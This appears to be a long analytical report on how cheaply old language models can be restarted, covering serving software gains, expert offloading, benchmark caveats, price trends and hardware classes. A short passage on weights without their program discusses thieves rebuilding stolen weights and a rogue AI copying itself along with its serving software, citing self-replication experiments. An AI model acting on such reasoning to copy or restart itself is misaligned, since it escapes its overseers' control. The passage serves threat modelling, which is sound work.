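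Separation doesn't always help. Nexithon Technologies cites a study of the TaiChi serving system, which found that shared machines do better when users mainly need the first token quickly, and separate machines do better when users need the later tokens quickly. A mixture of the two completed up to 40% more requests within their time limits. Quilici and colleagues found that separation gave AMD's MI355X chips only a slight gain under heavy load and made them slower when each user needed a fast response.

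Hosts can also spread the experts of a large model across a whole rack. When eight chips run DeepSeek-R1, each holds 32 of every layer's 256 experts, while in a 72-chip rack each holds three or four. Each chip in the rack therefore reads fewer weights per step and has more memory free for caches. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that B200s running R1 produced 941 tokens per second each in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 each in a 72-GPU rack. Hosts can't get this 4.4-fold gain by updating software alone, because it requires the rack's faster connections.

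### Experts in ordinary memory

Mixture-of-experts models allow a different saving for people who have very little GPU memory. Of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights, about 17 billion serve every token, and the remaining 654 billion belong to experts that most tokens skip. (These figures follow from its using 37 billion weights per token, including eight experts out of 256.)

At 4 bits each, the 17 billion weights take up about 8 GB, which fits on a gaming GPU. The experts take up 327 GB and can stay in ordinary memory. The CPU does their arithmetic, so their weights never cross the slow link to the GPU. Each token needs about 10 GB of expert weights. If the computer's memory delivers 400 GB per second, a reasonable assumption for a server with many memory channels, the model can generate at most 39 tokens per second. A 4-bit Llama 3.1 405B in the same memory could not exceed two tokens per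 second, because each token needs all 203 GB of its weights.

Buying 352 GB of home-computer memory would cost about $4,300 at the August 2026 price of $392 for 32 GB, although server memory costs more. The same amount cost between $1,200 and $1,500 a year earlier. Five H100s, the minimum for holding R1 entirely on GPUs at 4 bits, would cost $130,000 at Epoch AI's estimate of the 2025 price.

The method suits one or two conversations at a time. Running a hundred at once would use nearly all the experts at each step, so the computer would have to read over 310 GB from ordinary memory each time. Each user would then get little more than one token per second.

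### Gains measured on the same chips

The best evidence of how much software increases output comes from tests that keep the model and the chip the same. NVIDIA compared results from two rounds of MLPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The rounds were about six months apart, and both sets of results came from a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected Blackwell chips.

| Model | Test | Tokens per second per chip, first round | Second round | Gain |
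| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

In the server test, requests arrive at irregular times and the system must answer them within set limits, while in the offline test it has all the prompts from the start. NVIDIA credits the R1 gains to using fewer, faster kernels and dividing the attention work better among chips.

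NVIDIA made the comparison, but it lists the MLPerf entries it used, so others can check the totals. Nebius achieved the 2.77-fold gain. CoreWeave, another cloud company, appears to have reached only 5,574 tokens per second per chip on the same test, in the same round and with the same kind of rack. That is 1.9 times the earlier result but 31% below Nebius's. Benchmark results may also be better than customers see in practice. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that entrants often submit software built for the benchmark.

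SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), a benchmark that retests models as their software changes. NVIDIA used its data to report that output for DeepSeek V4 rose up to fivefold within about a month of the model's release. The chart of output compares results on the same hardware, GB200 NVL72 systems, at equal speeds per user. SemiAnalysis collected the data, but NVIDIA chose which results to highlight, and the fivefold gain is at the most favourable point on the curve.

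In an earlier case, the size of the gain depended heavily on which figures were used. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and two months later NVIDIA announced that the model's output per B200 had risen from about 6,000 to 30,000 tokens per second at 100 tokens per second per user. In the published InferenceMAX results, the gain at that speed was a little under twofold. NVIDIA reached 30,000, three times the published result, in its own tests with speculative decoding, partly by serving more users at once than the benchmark did.

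Very large gains usually mean that the first version of the software was poor. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per chip in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after developers made three changes to an open-source serving program. The chip had been running at about 5% of what it could do in February, so the 19-fold gain doesn't show how much a good operator's efficiency improved in those three months.

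NVIDIA advertises a combined gain of up to 20-fold from processing prompts separately from generating answers, spreading a model's experts across many chips, predicting several tokens at once and using 4-bit weights. Part of that gain comes from the 4-bit weights, so multiplying it by the savings from a smaller file would count that part twice.

### Why inference capacity grew faster than computing power

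*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) covers the world's stock of chips rather than individual models. The stock's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, a ratio of about 1.8. Nexithon Technologies attributes part of this difference to better serving software.

However, the calculation leaves out software progress. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Epoch AI's index models what the hardware could do. The index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache that processes about 1,000 new ones per request, then estimates how many such requests a chip could handle at once. The extra 1.8-fold increase reflects a combination of larger memory, higher memory bandwidth, faster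 links between chips and support for lower precision.

Most of it reflects a change in which chips companies own. By mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips accounted for about half of the stock's peak computing power and 73% of its modelled inference capacity. A person restarting an old model could get some of this benefit by moving to a Blackwell chip, but none by updating the software on an H100. The index also assumes very long conversations, which favour chips with a lot of memory, so the ratio would differ for short ones.

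In the same report, Epoch AI checked its predictions against Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, and GB300s achieved about half the predicted output. Better software could presumably close some of that gap, though the predictions may simply be too high.

### Busy hosts and lone operators

Most of the measured gains come from systems that serve hundreds of users. Someone with a single conversation can use only some of the techniques:

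| Technique | Busy host | One conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paged memory | Many more users per machine | Helps only if memory is nearly full |
| Continuous batching | Fuller batches | No gain |
| Reusing caches between turns | Large gain for agents | Large gain for agents |
| Fused kernels | Moderate gain | Up to about threefold in the TileRT test |
| Speculative decoding | Mainly at high speeds per user | About twofold in NVIDIA's Llama test |
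| Separate machines for prompts and answers | Often a gain | Rarely worth a second machine |
| Experts spread over a rack | Large gain | Little gain |
| Experts in ordinary memory | Too slow | Lets a much cheaper machine run the model |

The value of a large system depends heavily on serving many requests at once. In MLPerf results that Nexithon Technologies reports, a Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300 rack, produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 when serving five. Each of the five users got a response five times as fast, but the system's total output fell by a factor of 61. SemiWiki notes that the rack's advantage shrinks with very small batches because that work fits within a single eight-GPU server.

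For a dense model, memory bandwidth limits how much better kernels can increase speed. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B ran on eight H200s at just over half the maximum speed their memory bandwidth allowed, so perfect kernels would have slightly less than doubled its speed. Speculative decoding is therefore the main improvement still available to a lone operator of that model, apart from a smaller weight file. DeepSeek-R1 runs much further below its maximum, so better software could speed it up more.

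Output also depends on the operator's skill in configuring the software. In the tests by Quilici and colleagues, one way of splitting the attention work for a model called MiniMax M3 on GB200 chips gave only 60% of the output of a simpler method and took more than three times as long to produce the first token. A host with thousands of chips can pay engineers to find such problems, while a hobbyist will mostly use the settings the software's developers recommend.

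A restarted AI running many conversations in parallel could use nearly everything in the middle column if it had enough machines and could set them up.

### Most of the gain comes early

Engineers improve serving software for the models that people are using now. Right after a model's release, the software often lacks basic features or has serious faults, and fixing them brings quick gains. For example, Kimi K3 was too large for one eight-GPU B200 server, and at first vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the method that splits such a model across servers. B200 performance was very poor until developers fixed this.

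Later gains are usually smaller. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a software gain of up to 1.6-fold in the September 2026 MLPerf round, compared with the 2.77-fold rise in the round before. NVIDIA doesn't name the model, so the two figures may describe different models.

An old model can get another round of software improvements each time a new kind of chip arrives, as long as someone still wants to run it on that chip. Llama 3.1 405B's output in the server test rose by half even though the model was nearly two years old, because the GB300 was new and programmers were still learning to use it. Llama benefits from being a standard benchmark. Less famous models depend on sharing their design with popular ones, because faster attention kernels written for a new model will often work for an old one with the same kind of attention.

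Old chips can also lack software tuning. Quilici and colleagues report that Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because NVIDIA and vLLM's developers had not focused on tuning the model for those chips. This matters less for someone restarting a model from 2024, since engineers had already tuned models of that period for Hopper.

### Drivers, libraries and file formats

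Software can also make an old model harder to run. In August 2025, NVIDIA dropped support for the P100 and V100 in version 13 of CUDA, the layer that AI programs use to control its chips. Owners of those two chips have to stay on CUDA 12 and on serving software that still works with it.

Model libraries also drop old designs or stop maintaining them. Hugging Face no longer accepts changes to the code for Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, in its Transformers library, and advises users who have problems to install version 4.35 instead. In August 2023, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, replaced its GGML file format with GGUF and stopped reading the old files, though its developers supplied a script to convert them.

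The old software versions remain available after these changes. Someone who stores the weights with a working copy of the software and drivers can run the model on the original type of chip for as long as such chips last. But frozen software misses later improvements and may have no kernels for newer chips. To benefit from a better chip, the operator has to update the software, which is more likely to break something the older and less common the model is.

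Highly specialised software becomes outdated fastest. TileRT needs exact driver versions, and its developers have to prepare it separately for each model design. By August 2026 its public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. SemiAnalysis had already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark by then, although the model was only one generation old. Conventional programs such as vLLM are slower for a single user but support many more models, so they are a safer choice for weights that may be stored for years.

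### Weights without their program

Open-weight models come with instructions and usually with working code, but a stolen copy of a closed model might not. A company can keep its serving program on different systems from the weights, and the program may depend on internal tools that would not run elsewhere. Thieves who copied only the weights would have to write a replacement program.

The file normally stores the weights as named tables, whose sizes reveal the number of layers and the width of the network. It may lack other details, such as how the model tracks the order of tokens, how it chooses experts, or which piece of text each token number stands for. If the company used its own compressed format, they would also have to decode it.

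They could at least test their guesses by checking how well the model predicts ordinary text. It does this well when the code is correct and produces nonsense when there is a serious mistake. Small mistakes are harder to spot because they might only make the model somewhat worse at long tasks. If the design resembled that of a published model, an experienced engineer could probably get the model working, though perhaps at a fraction of its original speed.

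A rogue AI that copied itself would have good reason to take the serving software along with the weights. In the self-replication experiments by Pan and colleagues, success required starting a working copy, not just moving a file. A dormant copy prepared by an AI may therefore be easier to restart than one left by a careless thief.

Coding agents make this repair work cheaper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code.

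That 25% is probably too pessimistic for repairs. OpenAI's engineers work on new systems, while someone reviving an old open model can often check the results against saved output from the original program, and an agent can keep trying until they match. Making the model fast is harder. SemiAnalysis reports that coding agents speed up the tuning of TileRT when the work follows a known pattern, but that new kinds of optimization still need an expert. Agents will probably soon remove most of the labour of getting an old model to run, but less of the labour of matching published benchmark speeds.

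### The cost of keeping the file

Storage adds almost nothing to the cost of revival. The 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB. At Amazon's long-standing list price for standard cloud storage, 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it costs about $19 a month, or $224 a year. A year's storage therefore costs about as much as six hours on the 16 H100s that run this version, at the March 2026 contract price. A 4-bit copy costs about a quarter as much to store, and an offline drive costs nothing after its purchase.

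A careful owner keeps a spare copy of the weights file and occasionally checks both copies against a stored checksum, a short number calculated from the file. If any part of the file changes, so does the number. Storing the serving software as well takes little extra space. An owner who does this has no financial reason to delete an old model, and someone who finds the file years later won't have to rebuild the software.

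## How fast the cost of one unchanged model has fallen

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 900 a year, depending on who measured it and how. The cost of running one unchanged model has usually fallen much more slowly. Before rents rose in 2026, a large host's cost per token for Llama 3.1 405B fell by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 a year, and a lone operator's cost probably fell more slowly. The cost of running DeepSeek-R1 fell much faster for large hosts, but not for lone operators.

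### Prices for a fixed score

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which any model matched certain scores on six benchmarks over three years. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

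Newer models produced most of these declines. The table shows which models set the price for a score of at least 50% on GPQA Diamond, the science test:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $3.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
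| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price of achieving this score fell 29-fold in the five months after Llama 3.1 405B came out, mainly because Microsoft released Phi 4, a far smaller model. The data include only one price for Llama, so this drop is not evidence that Llama became cheaper to run.

A few models appear at more than one date. The price of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 in December 2023 to $0.13 in April 2024, and that of Llama 2 13B fell from $0.35 to $0.22 over almost the same months. At those rates, both prices would fall by a factor of three to four in a year. But these were small models in a very young market, and the data cover only about four months.

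Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first posted in November 2025, found slower declines of 5 to 10 times a year. They combined Epoch AI's test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

log(*price of running the test*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*score*) + *c* × *time*,

where logit(*score*) is log(*score* ÷ (1 − *score*)) and *c* measures how fast the price changes at a given score. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

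Their estimates are lower partly because they priced the whole test rather than a single token. Recent reasoning models write far more tokens per question, which offsets part of the fall in price per token. An unchanged model writes about as many tokens per question as it always did, so this effect makes little difference to the cost of running it.

### Taking out competition and hardware

A price can fall because the seller's profit margin shrinks. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should sell for close to cost. They then adjusted for hardware progress, using an earlier Epoch AI estimate that a fixed amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year. On the science test, for example, this adjustment lowers the factor from 4.6 to 3.2 (4.6 × 0.7).

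| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Practice AIME problems | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | Too few models | Too few models |

These are the factors by which prices fell each year. The software estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, so prices on that test may have risen.

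Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of three to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly enough to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. None of these can make a finished model cheaper to run. The factor also depends on which models they included. Across all 72 open-weight results on the science test, not just the best-value models, prices fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and that figure still includes hardware progress.

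In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues come closer to isolating the price change that matters for a stored model. They treat the price per token as the number of weights a model uses per token multiplied by the price per weight. Only the price per weight can fall for an unchanged model, and it fell relatively slowly among high-quality models. However, they compare models of different ages at mid-2025 prices, so their results show that newer designs cost less per weight, not that any one model became cheaper over time.

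The later paper also excludes price increases, which Gundlach and colleagues usually traced to cheap hosts no longer offering the model. That makes sense for a study of technical progress, but it omits some of the most relevant evidence about what can happen to the price of an old model.

### A claim that hardware contributed nothing

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes −0.9% of the fall in token prices to GPU hardware and 103.7% to a productivity residual. Du concludes that software and model design drove the decline. If this applied to a stored model, newer chips would not make it cheaper to run.

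The paper's method doesn't support the split. Du used token prices for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models and 62 milestone prices, but no series of hardware prices. The paper gives no formula or table for the split, and the two percentages add up to 102.8%.

A residual is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so it would include any fall in profit margins. Du argues elsewhere in the paper that competition drove price cuts after May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with attributing the whole decline to productivity. The prices also come from different models, so the residual would include any saving from better model design. The headline 600-fold fall, for example, is from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025.

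The small negative number would make sense if Du had measured the price of a GPU instead of the price of computing. Each generation of GPUs cost more but did far more work, and a calculation based on price alone would assign that extra work to the residual. This explanation is a guess, but Du's conclusion is clearly wrong for DeepSeek-R1, which costs far less per token on newer chips with the same weights.

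### DeepSeek-R1 on old and new chips

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running R1 at 8 bits on H100s and on a rack of Blackwell chips. It uses July 2026 estimates of what a very large cloud company pays per hour to own and run each chip: $1.17 for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200. Costs are per million tokens of input and output combined, with eight times as much input as output.

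| Tokens per second for each user | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

The ratio grows because the H100s lose most of the benefit of batching at higher speeds. They handle about 95 conversations at once at the slowest speed in the table but only 16 at the fastest. A host that wants the cheapest tokens would accept slow answers, so a ratio of seven or less is the fairest measure of the saving.

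NVIDIA advertises a much larger fall in cost. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* reports the company's claim that the cost per token is 35 times lower on a GB300 than on an H200. The GB300 costs 1.9 times as much per hour but produces up to 65 times as many tokens, and 65 ÷ 1.9 is about 35. The 65 is a maximum that applies at one favourable speed.

Some of the data are inconsistent. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* gives a GB200 cost of $0.21 at 98 tokens per second, about twice the $0.11 in the table for nearly the same speed. The figures at the slower end look more reliable. The same page gives $0.10 there for the GB200 and $0.81 for the H200, about eight times as much.

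A separate result supports the low cost on Blackwell. CoreWeave ran R1 on 68 GB200 chips with 16,384 requests at once and got 6,496 output tokens per second from each chip. At $1.86 an hour per chip, a million output tokens cost about 8 cents.

### Multiplying the factors

A rough estimate of how much cheaper an unchanged model has become is

*total saving* = *newer chips* × *better software* × *fewer bits per weight*.

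The main danger is counting the same gain twice. Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic, so a comparison of an 8-bit model on an H100 with a 4-bit model on a GB300 already includes the gain from quantization. SemiAnalysis' July 2026 figures likewise include two years of work on Blackwell software and the benefit of spreading experts across a rack. Multiplying NVIDIA's factor of 35 by the 2.8-fold software gain in the MLPerf results and by another 1.5 for 4-bit weights would give almost 150, several times the true figure.

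The estimates below avoid this by comparing chips at the same precision where possible and counting only software gains on the older chips. They cover the period from each model's release to July 2026 and leave out the 2026 rise in rents.

| Factor | Llama 3.1 405B, large host | DeepSeek-R1, large host | Llama 3.1 405B, lone operator | DeepSeek-R1, lone operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer chips | 2 | 4–7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
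| Better software | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 | 1.1–2.2 | 1–2 |
| Fewer bits | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 | 1–1.8 | 1–1.5 |
| Total | 2.4–6 | 6–32 | 1.3–4.8 | 1.1–3.3 |
| Years | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factor per year | 1.5–2.5 | 3–10 | 1.1–2.2 | 1.1–2.2 |

**Newer chips.** For R1, the upper figure of seven comes from comparing H100s with the GB200 rack. The lower figure is for hosts with ordinary eight-chip servers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.439 on an H100 and $0.103 on a B300, a ratio of 4.3. The page is set to 4-bit weights, so even this ratio may include some effect from quantization.

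No similar comparison covers Llama 3.1 405B, but Ornn's September 2026 costs for Llama 2 70B, another dense model, give some idea. A million tokens cost $0.26 on an H100 and $0.16 on a B200. If Ornn's rents were in the same ratio as Nebius's list prices that month, the B200 produced about three times as many tokens per hour as the H100. At that rate and SemiAnalysis' ownership costs, a token would cost about half as much on a B200 as on an H100.

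Lone operators gain much less, because the memory bandwidth a dollar buys has grown by only about 8% a year.

The ranges for better software are partly judgement. Software for running dense models was already fairly good in July 2024, so a busy host of Llama had limited room to improve. The upper figure for a lone operator is the 2.2-fold speedup NVIDIA got on eight H200s with newer software and speculative decoding.

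R1 came out before most hosts had learned to serve such a large mixture-of-experts model, so early gains were probably substantial. Chen and colleagues launched their benchmark in October 2025, too late to record those gains. By then, the software for older chips had matured. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that over the next four months, R1's output did not change on single H200 servers running NVIDIA's software, but doubled at some speeds on B200s running SGLang.

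**Fewer bits.** Good 4-bit copies of Llama were possible from the start, so a lone operator's only new saving comes from better methods below 4 bits, which are worth a factor of up to 1.8. For large hosts, the new saving comes from 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell. Patel and colleagues report that a GB300 rack produced up to 65 times as many R1 tokens as H100s when the rack ran at 8 bits, and up to 100 times as many when it ran at 4 bits. This suggests that moving from 8 bits to 4 increases output by a factor of about 1.5.

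R1's launch price offers a rough check on its total. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, according to Du, and more for output. The lowest cost on SemiAnalysis' charts in July 2026 was $0.052 per million tokens, on a GB300 rack at 4 bits, and the GB200's was $0.082. If the launch price roughly matched DeepSeek's costs, R1 became at least 7 times cheaper in 18 months by the GB200 figure and 11 times cheaper by the GB300 figure. That is 3.5 to 5 times a year, in the lower half of the range in the table. The check is rough because DeepSeek may have charged more or less than its costs.

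The rapid fall in the cost of running R1 probably won't be typical of old models. R1 came out when software for its design was immature, shortly before large hosts could get rack-sized systems that suited it unusually well. The cost of running a model released today on mature software and Blackwell racks has less room to fall.

### What hosts have charged for Llama 3.1 405B

Market prices are another way to estimate how much cheaper a model has become. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives early prices for Llama 3.1 405B from December 2024 or January 2025. The cheapest host charged $0.90 per million tokens, the median was about $3.50, and the most expensive charged $9.50, assuming three input tokens for each output token.

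Later prices show no clear fall. At the start of 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, listed the chat version at $3.50 for both input and output, and a notice said it would withdraw the model on 6 February. The price tracker LosClouds still listed the price as $3.50 on 5 April. By this measure, the typical price had not changed in 15 months.

The base version, which has no chat training, cost $4.00 on an OpenRouter page from 2025 and the same on 7 February 2026, according to Price Per Token's *Llama 3.1 405B (base) API Pricing 2026* (2026). An undated copy of OpenRouter's page lists it at $2.00, so the price may have doubled or halved at some point.

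TokenCalc's *Meta Llama/Meta Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, also undated, lists a cheaper offer from Nebius, at $1.00 for input and $3.00 for output. With MIRI's mix of tokens, that comes to $1.50, less than half the usual price but more than the cheapest host charged in the early snapshot.

The list price is probably a poor measure of cost. The cost estimates imply that a large host's cost at least halved between July 2024 and July 2026, while the usual list price stayed at $3.50.

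### Why list prices mislead

The price can include a large margin. At the March 2026 contract price, a fully loaded server with eight H100s could run Llama 3.1 405B for about $1.10 to $2.00 per million tokens, counting input and output together. A host charging $3.50 would have made a good profit on a busy server. The host charging $0.90 had unusually cheap chips or very good software, or was losing money. MIRI considers losses plausible, because hosts may accept them for a while to win customers.

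Companies also leave the prices of old models unchanged. In MIRI's data, Amazon's cloud service charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for the newer Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are the same size, so the older one cannot have cost four times as much to run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are sold, even though serving them presumably gets cheaper.

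Prices can rise without any change in the model. The programmer Willison notes that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026, from $2 to $4 for input and from $10 to $20 for output.

Demirer and colleagues found that in any given week, a host had a 5.5% chance of changing its price for a particular open model, compared with 1.8% for closed models. At that rate, a host changes an open model's price about three times a year. Prices for the most popular open models fell on average, but hosts still charged widely different amounts for the same weights.

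Some of that variation exists because hosts don't all sell the same thing. One host in MIRI's data charged $0.27 for the standard Llama 3.3 70B and $0.20 for an openly labelled 8-bit version. MIRI suspects that others quantize without saying so. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six open models by sending them the same questions. On a small set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored from 40% to 75% depending on the host. Even hosts that advertised the same precision could differ sharply, so the label is not a reliable guide to performance.

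In larger tests by He and colleagues, a host's price had almost no correlation with its accuracy (typically 0.05), though more expensive hosts were consistently faster. A falling price could therefore mean that a host had found a cheaper way to run the original model, or that it had started serving a worse copy.

Another problem is that hosts drop old models. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosts on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 a year earlier, but they competed mostly over popular models. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one, and a single remaining host has little reason to cut its price.

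A host with few customers may not be able to cut its price either, because it can't fill its batches and its cost per token rises towards that of a lone operator. The large-host estimates therefore apply to an old model only while it is still popular, or if its operator has enough work to fill a server.

For these reasons, the cost estimates are a better guide than list prices to how much cheaper a stored model has become to run. But the list price stayed at $3.50, so the public may get none of the saving.

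### What 2026 did to the decline

A large host that already owned its chips kept all the gains in the table of factors. One that rented Blackwell chips at spot prices lost about half the gain from newer hardware on R1 and all of it on Llama.

At the slowest speed in SemiAnalysis' comparison, a GB200 produces about 11 times as many R1 tokens per hour as an H100. If a GB200 rented for the same $8.77 an hour as a B200 in October 2026, it cost three times as much as an H100 had a year earlier. At that rent, newer chips cut the cost per token by a factor of 3.7 instead of seven. For a dense model such as Llama, a B200 produces only about three times as many tokens per hour as an H100, so the higher rent cancelled the whole gain.

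The next table gives the estimates as yearly changes in cost per token. The right-hand column is for an operator who rents in October 2026, and is calculated as if rents at each model's release were the same as just before the 2026 rise. H100 rents were probably higher than that in July 2024, so the figures for Llama may understate the fall.

| Operator | Yearly change without the 2026 rent rise | Yearly change with it |
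| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, large host | −35% to −60% | −5% to −40% |
| DeepSeek-R1, large host | −70% to −90% | −45% to −80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, lone operator on H100s | −10% to −55% | +5% to −50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, lone operator on H200s | −5% to −55% | +85% to no change |

Lone operators' costs had fallen less, so the rise in rents could cancel all their savings. If a lone operator's cost had been falling by a quarter each year, the 40% rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts cancelled more than a year of savings. Renters who paid close to SemiAnalysis' composite price, which barely moved, avoided most of the increase.

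The last row is the worst case because Ornn's H200 price more than tripled during 2026. An operator could avoid much of that increase by running a 4-bit copy of R1 on eight H100s. Someone buying a machine had no similar alternative, because workstation cards and ordinary memory had also become much more expensive.

For a lone operator, finding a cheap supplier could cut costs more than two years of technical progress would. *The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists mid-2026 H100 rental prices from $1.25 an hour, for chips the supplier can take back at any time, to $8.00 at the largest cloud companies. Running Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s at 50 tokens per second would cost $56 per million tokens at the lowest price and $356 at the highest.

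## Which machines and which people can restart an old model

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, running it at a useful speed took at least half a server of data-centre chips. Since March 2025, some desktop computers have had enough memory for a 4-bit copy. Those computers became much more expensive during 2026, so buyers are worse off than in early 2025, but people who bought one earlier can still run the model.

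### Classes of machine

The table below assumes that the weights can fill 80% of a machine's memory, which leaves the rest for the key-value cache and other programs. At 4 bits each weight takes half a byte, so

*largest model in billions of weights* = 1.6 × *memory in GB*.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, late 2026 | Largest model at 4 bits | Number in existence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
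| Ordinary laptop | 16–32 GB | About 0.1 TB/s | Usually already owned | 25–50 billion weights | Over 150 million |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | $6,599 | 50 billion | About 700,000 in November 2025 |
| Workstation with NVIDIA's GB10 chip | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | About $10,000 | 200 billion | No public count |
| Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $11,299 | 410 billion | Perhaps tens of thousands |
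| Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $22,299 | 820 billion | Fewer still |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 26.4 TB/s | $200,000–$320,000 for the chips | 1 trillion | At most 2.5 million |
| Two such servers, linked | 1,280 GB | 52.8 TB/s | $400,000–$640,000 for the chips | 2 trillion | At most 1.3 million pairs |

The gaming card's price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* and is the lowest it found at a large American retailer on 15 November. In the GB10 workstation and the Mac Studio, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so nearly all of it can hold weights. The price of the 256 GB Mac comes from Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, and that of the 512 GB version from TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). The laptop's bandwidth is a typical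 figure for recent models.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $40,000 for one data-centre chip of the H100's generation or the next. For the servers, the table multiplies this price by the number of chips. A complete server costs more than the chips alone. The Chinese quote for an H100 server is 3.4 million yuan, or nearly half a million dollars.

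Shared-memory machines are the cheapest way to buy enough memory for a large model. A gigabyte costs about $44 on either Mac, $78 on a GB10 workstation, $206 on the gaming card and at least $310 on an H100. But shared-memory machines read their memory slowly for their size. The 256 GB Mac holds eight times as much as the gaming card but reads its memory only two-thirds as fast.

### How many of each exist

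The prices are fairly reliable, but the counts are rough. The best data on home computers come from Valve's monthly survey of the hardware used by customers of Steam, its PC games store. According to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese report on the November survey, 41% of the machines had 16 GB of ordinary memory and 37% had 32 GB. *第三方机构估算 Steam 月活用户突破 2 亿大关* (杨, 2026) describes an estimate by the research firm GameDiscoverCo that Steam has a little over 200 million monthly users. The firm scaled up the number of users Valve reports for the European Union and checked the result against growth since 2021, when Valve last gave a worldwide total. Together, these figures imply more than 150 million machines with 16 or 32 GB. The true number is higher, since most office laptops never run Steam.

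The count of RTX 5090s uses the same method. *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (Lilly, 2025) reports that 0.36% of surveyed machines had one in November 2025, or about 700,000 out of 200 million. This count is a year old and omits cards in offices and AI workstations.

Steam's figures for graphics memory are less reliable. Between October and November 2026, the share of machines with 24 GB cards fell from 5.4% to 2.3%. That would mean six million cards disappeared in a month, so it's much more likely that the sample changed. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026) also reports that Valve fixed a fault that misreported the memory of some cards. Any count of high-memory gaming cards could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

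Apple doesn't publish sales figures for the Mac Studio or for its highest-memory versions. It sells about 25 million Macs a year. The "tens of thousands" in the table is based only on the assumption that one in a thousand of those has 256 GB of memory or more, which would be 25,000 a year.

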